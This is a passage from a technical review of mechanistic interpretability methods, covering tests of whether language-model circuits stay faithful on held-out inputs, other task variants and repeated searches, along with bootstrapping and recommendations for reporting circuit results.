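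A tougher comparison set each circuit against the same number of connections from the top of the original gradient ranking. MechRL's circuits were at least as faithful on nine of ten behaviours (the seven new ones and three from training). Between 30% and 50% of the connections in each circuit came from below the ranking's cutoff, and deleting them reduced faithfulness on nine of the ten. This is better evidence that the policy learned something, because the baseline already contains most of the connections an easy method would find.

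Khadka also compared MechRL with two other searches that aimed for a faithfulness of at least 0.9. For each new behaviour, the policy first had some extra training. The table gives the number of connections in each circuit.

| Behaviour | ACDC | Integrated gradients, greedy construction | MechRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Gendered pronouns | 67 | 100 | 390 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 163 | 700 | 440 |
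| Opposite syllogism | 155 | 2,000 | 700 |

ACDC found the smallest circuit that reached the target on nine of the ten behaviours, but on country capitals it never reached 0.9. It ran the model between 3,400 and 20,000 times per behaviour, while MechRL ran it about 2,500 times, not counting the policy's training.

The agreement circuit that passed Khadka's checks had 480 connections, almost three times as many as ACDC needed. Ablating it destroyed the behaviour, random sets of its size failed, and it contained nearly all the known components. Surplus connections don't lower the score on any of these checks, so only the comparison with ACDC revealed them.

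## Testing a circuit on new inputs and repeated runs

Most of the checks so far use prompts much like the ones in the search, so a circuit can pass them by fitting their form. In prompts like "The key to the cabinet", the subject is always the second word. A circuit that reads grammatical number from the second word would give the same answers on these prompts as one that finds the subject. Distinguishing the two requires a sentence with the subject elsewhere, such as "Yesterday the key to the cabinet".

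Researchers can test a circuit on new data in three ways:

- Held-out examples of the same form show whether the circuit depends on the particular examples in the search.
- Other forms of the same task show whether it depends on the template.
- A repeated search on a new sample shows whether the choice of components depends on which examples the search happened to use.

None of these covers every possible input, which researchers have managed only in small networks, by certifying faithfulness over continuous ranges of inputs.

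Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, ran all three checks. They looked for circuits that predict whether a person or a thing comes next. For example, a person should follow "The victim was examined by the", while a thing or an event should follow "The victim was blinded by the". They searched on 500 sentence pairs per model and evaluated the circuits on the remaining pairs, aiming for at least 85% faithfulness. Repeating the search on three samples gave circuits that overlapped by 80–100%.

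They then changed the sentences, the possible answers (names instead of common nouns), or both. The table shows each circuit's accuracy, with the full model's in brackets.

| Model | New sentences | New answers | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 95% (85%) | 69% (100%) | 5% (86%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70% (92%) | 83% (100%) | 47% (84%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91% (89%) | 89% (100%) | 17% (94%) |
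| Qwen 3 4B | 33% (84%) | 79% (100%) | 52% (94%) |

The circuits were stable across samples, but none of them came close to the full model when both the sentences and the answers were new. The held-out test was also fairly easy, because Punzo and colleagues built their sentences by combining lists of nouns and verbs, so the held-out pairs reuse many words from the search. They suggest that future tests keep the search and test words separate.

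### Circuits scored on other forms of a task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested transfer between forms on a larger scale in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding, in which the model reads a list of boxes and their contents and then says what a named box contains. The variants they compared differed in one respect, such as the number of names or the wording.

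For each variant, they ranked connections with integrated gradients on 600 prompts and kept the top 5%. They scored the circuit on 200 held-out prompts of the same variant, then on prompts of the other variants. Transfer from variant A to variant B failed if

faithfulness of B's circuit on B − faithfulness of A's circuit on B > noise

The noise in a circuit's score was estimated by repeatedly resampling the test prompts and measuring how much the score changed. For a typical variant, the noise was about 0.06.

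Of 136 pairs of variants in three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither. The table shows five of these pairs.

| Model | Variants A and B | A's circuit on A | B's circuit on A | A's circuit on B | B's circuit on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Adding two numbers; adding three | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| GPT-2 small | IOI with names; IOI with "Person X" and "Person Y" | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
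| Llama 3.1 8B | IOI with three names; IOI with an extra sentence | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | First box in a list of eight; eighth box | 0.80 | 1.22 | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Third box; eighth box | 1.08 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.93 |

The addition circuits worked equally well on both variants, even though they overlapped by only 36%. The circuit for the first box recovered just 27% of the model's behaviour on the eighth, so someone who tested it only on questions about the first box would have greatly overestimated how widely it applies.

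The rule for failure treats a higher score as better even above 1. In the last row, the eighth-box circuit's 0.96 on the third box counts as a failure because the third box's own circuit scored 1.08. But 0.96 is closer to the full model's score of 1, so if the rule used distance from 1, this pair would transfer in one direction. The failure to transfer between names and letters is more convincing because it occurred in both directions in all three models, with every score below 1.

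If one variant's circuit fails on a second variant, but the second variant's circuit works on the first, this is weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than failure in both directions. Rai and colleagues note that one variant's mechanism may include the other's, or the two may partly overlap.

### Why a broader dataset can hide the problem

Searching on many forms of input at once can combine separate mechanisms into one circuit. Rai and colleagues showed this by mixing different tasks. In Llama 3.1 8B, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. About 98% of its connections were also in at least one of the separate circuits.

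The mixed circuit's scores don't show that it contains two mechanisms. This isn't always the case. With plain attribution patching, the circuit from the same mixture scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before the search:

1. Compute an attribution score for every connection on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total attribution, ignoring signs.
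3. Compress these marks to 20 numbers per prompt and use a clustering algorithm to group similar prompts.
4. Search for a circuit in each group.

In mixtures of different tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task. The method was less successful within tasks. For the seven pairs that had failed in both directions, it mostly put the two variants in separate groups. The resulting circuits clearly covered different variants for four pairs, while random grouping produced a comparable division for two. For the other pairs, the method wasn't consistently better than random grouping. Rai and colleagues also had to set the number of groups within each task to the known number of variants, because the automatic choice created too many. Researchers can use the method to find where mechanisms might differ, but they still need to check its groups with transfer tests.

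### When different circuits do the same thing

The addition circuits transferred despite their low overlap. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits with low overlap share a mechanism. They used their copying task, in which the prompt repeats the first five words of a random sequence and the model must supply the sixth, and varied only how common the words were in the model's training data. They ran ACDC on three samples from each of four frequency bands, plus a control condition that mixed the bands.

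In the four largest models, circuits for rare words were bigger than those for common words (3.2% of the connections compared with 2.5% in Pythia-1.4b). Circuits from the same frequency band overlapped only slightly more than circuits from different bands (38.5% compared with 36.6% in Pythia-1.4b), so most of the variation appeared even when the search was repeated on the same kind of words.

Bayat Makou and colleagues give several reasons to think that the circuits share a mechanism:

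- On average, a circuit's accuracy was only two or three percentage points higher on its own band than on the others.
- In models with more than 70 million parameters, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions accounted for at least 99% of the accuracy that the full circuit added to the connections found in all five.
- When they replaced the vector at the prediction position with one from another prompt, the model gave the other prompt's answer about equally often whether or not the prompts came from the same band.
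- Their method did detect separate mechanisms in the small transformers trained on two rules. Circuits were 99.9% accurate on their own rule but only 57.7% accurate on the other, where guessing would give 50%.

The vector replacement is weaker evidence than the transfer tests. It worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410m, where the vector probably already contains the answer. Replacing it would then change the output regardless of how the model computed the answer.

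Bayat Makou and colleagues also report that connections specific to one band help the other bands nearly as much as their own. In all five models, however, the reported gains equal the difference between the shared connections and the full circuit. The test therefore seems to have added every connection outside the shared set, which would make it another comparison of full circuits.

Transfer also depended on direction, which the average score doesn't show. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands were only 71.7% accurate on rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. In a smaller study of subject–verb agreement, rare-word circuits weren't consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of five models. This fits their explanation and suggests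 that the common-word circuits lack some useful parts of a shared mechanism, but it also means that the circuits aren't fully interchangeable.

A circuit's measured accuracy depends on whether the test includes only its individual connections or every outgoing connection of the components involved. In Pythia-1.4b, the connections shared by all five conditions scored about 12% under the first test and about 97% under the second, a difference of 85 points. The second, looser test therefore doesn't show that each circuit also needs connections outside this shared set, or that different searches choose different ones.

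### Where variation between searches comes from

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) distinguishes variation between samples of the same data, between wordings, and between individual inputs. To measure variation between samples, Wu et al. drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the circuits from each.

They trace some of this variation to integrated gradients. When the method blends the token vectors of two prompts in equal steps, a component's activation may change by very different amounts at each step. Integrated gradients ignores this and multiplies the total change by the average gradient. Wu and colleagues use conductance instead:

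conductance = Σ (change in activation during step i) × (gradient at the start of step i)

Suppose the output score rises one-for-one with a neuron's activation until the activation reaches 0.2, then stays flat. The activation goes from 0 to 0.2 in the first step, where the gradient is 1, and from 0.2 to 2 in the second, where the gradient is 0. Integrated gradients multiplies the total change in activation by the average gradient, which gives 2 × 0.5 = 1. Conductance multiplies each step's gradient by the change in activation during that step, which gives 0.2 × 1 + 1.8 × 0 = 0.2, the true change in the score. In the experiments, circuits based on conductance overlapped between samples at least as much as those based on integrated gradients, with similar faithfulness.

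Even with better scoring, circuits differed between wordings. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement sentences in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Since a task can have endless templates, they argue that finding a comprehensive circuit for it may be impossible. Training models to have very few non-zero weights didn't solve the problem, because their circuits overlapped more across different tasks as well as across templates.

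The overlaps don't fully support this conclusion, because circuits with little overlap can still transfer. The templates also differ in which noun determines the verb. In some it is the first noun. In others it is the last word before the verb, so the model doesn't need to move information about number between positions, and a different circuit would make sense. Yao and colleagues' agreement circuit, found in another model, did transfer to sentences from Wikipedia. But a circuit may fail on a template it hasn't been tested on. In one case, Wu and colleagues patched a circuit found on one sentence to make a plural verb more likely in another, and the model favoured singular verbs instead.

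### Faithfulness on a single input

To study individual inputs, Wu and colleagues use unfaithfulness, the distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1:

U = |1 − (circuit's shift / full model's shift)|

The shift is the change in the output score between the two prompts in a pair. On one sentence pair, U was 0.267 for a circuit of 31 connections but rose to around 80 as the circuit grew.

Adding a connection can worsen the match, as in other tests that aren't monotonic. Dividing a modest error by a small shift in the full model then makes the error look very large. The score in this invented example is a difference in probability.

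| Input | Full model's shift | Circuit's shift | Gap | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak preference | 0.001 | 0.081 | 0.08 | 80 |
| Strong preference | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.4 |

The circuit is further from the model on the second input, but its unfaithfulness is 200 times lower. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in real data, where inputs with small shifts tended to have high unfaithfulness, while the unnormalized gap tended to grow with the shift.

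Unfaithfulness still varied widely between inputs when the researchers searched for a separate circuit on each one, so averaging over prompts wasn't the main cause of the variation. They also found that when the model's response is weak, low-ranking connections make up more of the total attribution. A circuit of fixed size therefore leaves out a larger share of the attribution on those inputs.

Wu and colleagues call this variation largely benign. That seems right for many of the extreme values, but a general correlation can't show that the circuit is adequate on any particular input. Reporting both the gap and U would help readers tell a real failure from the effect of a small denominator.

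To make the curves easier to read, Wu and colleagues also define a pessimistic score, which is the worst unfaithfulness at a given size or any larger size tested. Here is how it works with invented numbers:

| Connections | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithfulness | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Pessimistic unfaithfulness | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The pessimistic score never rises as the circuit grows, so a small circuit can't score well because of a chance dip in the curve. But a small circuit that works can score badly just because a larger one from the same ranking fails. The score is therefore better for comparing rankings than for deciding whether a particular minimal circuit is faithful.

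### Resampling the data and keeping what recurs

Bootstrapping estimates, without collecting new data, how much a result depends on the sample. A researcher draws many datasets from the original, each the same size as the original and sampled with replacement, so some examples appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher then runs the search on each dataset and counts how often it selects each component.

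Suppose a search on five sentence pairs keeps every neuron with an average attribution score of at least 0.4.

| Neuron | Scores on the five pairs | Average | Kept in resampled searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| b | 2.5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 67% |

The original search can't distinguish the neurons because their averages are equal. But neuron b depends entirely on the first pair, which is missing from about a third of the resampled datasets. A rule that keeps only neurons selected at least 90% of the time would drop neuron b.

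The sign filter of Nikankin and colleagues is an example of bootstrapping. Across ten samples, 9.1% of connections for IOI in GPT-2 small had both positive and negative scores, as did 6.5% for multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5. They kept a connection only if this interval lay entirely on one side of a threshold:

average score ± 1.96 × standard deviation / √(number of resamples)

This interval is too narrow for judging whether a score would hold up on new data. The standard deviation across resamples already estimates the uncertainty in the score. Dividing it by the square root of the number of resamples makes the score look more certain than it is, and with enough resamples almost any connection would pass. If ten resamples give an average of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.02, the interval is 0.008 to 0.032, and the connection passes a threshold of zero. Without the division, the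 interval is −0.019 to 0.059, and the connection fails.

Keeping only the components that recur across runs can also break a circuit if some components can substitute for each other. If three heads are interchangeable and each search keeps one at random, each head appears in about a third of the circuits. Keeping only heads that appear in most circuits would then remove all three, so researchers need to run the faithfulness test again on the combined circuit.

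Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three independent searches and keeping the connections that most of them find, which raised accuracy by about five percentage points in their study. For models with a billion or more parameters, they recommend at least five searches. Repeated searches can take a lot of compute. Their 75 searches on the copying task took about 736 GPU-hours. Resampling also can't show whether a circuit depends on a template if every example follows that template.

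### What to report about a circuit

A report of a circuit should give readers enough information to judge how far the result applies:

- **Data split:** which prompts the researchers used to search, to choose the circuit's size and to test it; whether the sets share words or templates; and whether the researchers excluded prompts that the model got wrong.
- **Size and unit:** how many components the circuit has, what counts as one, and whether the test kept only the selected connections or all outgoing connections of the components involved. The replacement value belongs here too.
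- **Spread over samples:** how many times the researchers repeated the search, how often each component recurred, and how well a circuit from one sample worked on another.
- **Other forms of the task:** the circuit's score on each form, alongside the scores of the full model and of a circuit found on that form.
- **Results per input:** the range of scores as well as the average, the unnormalized gap between circuit and model, and how often the two give the same answer.
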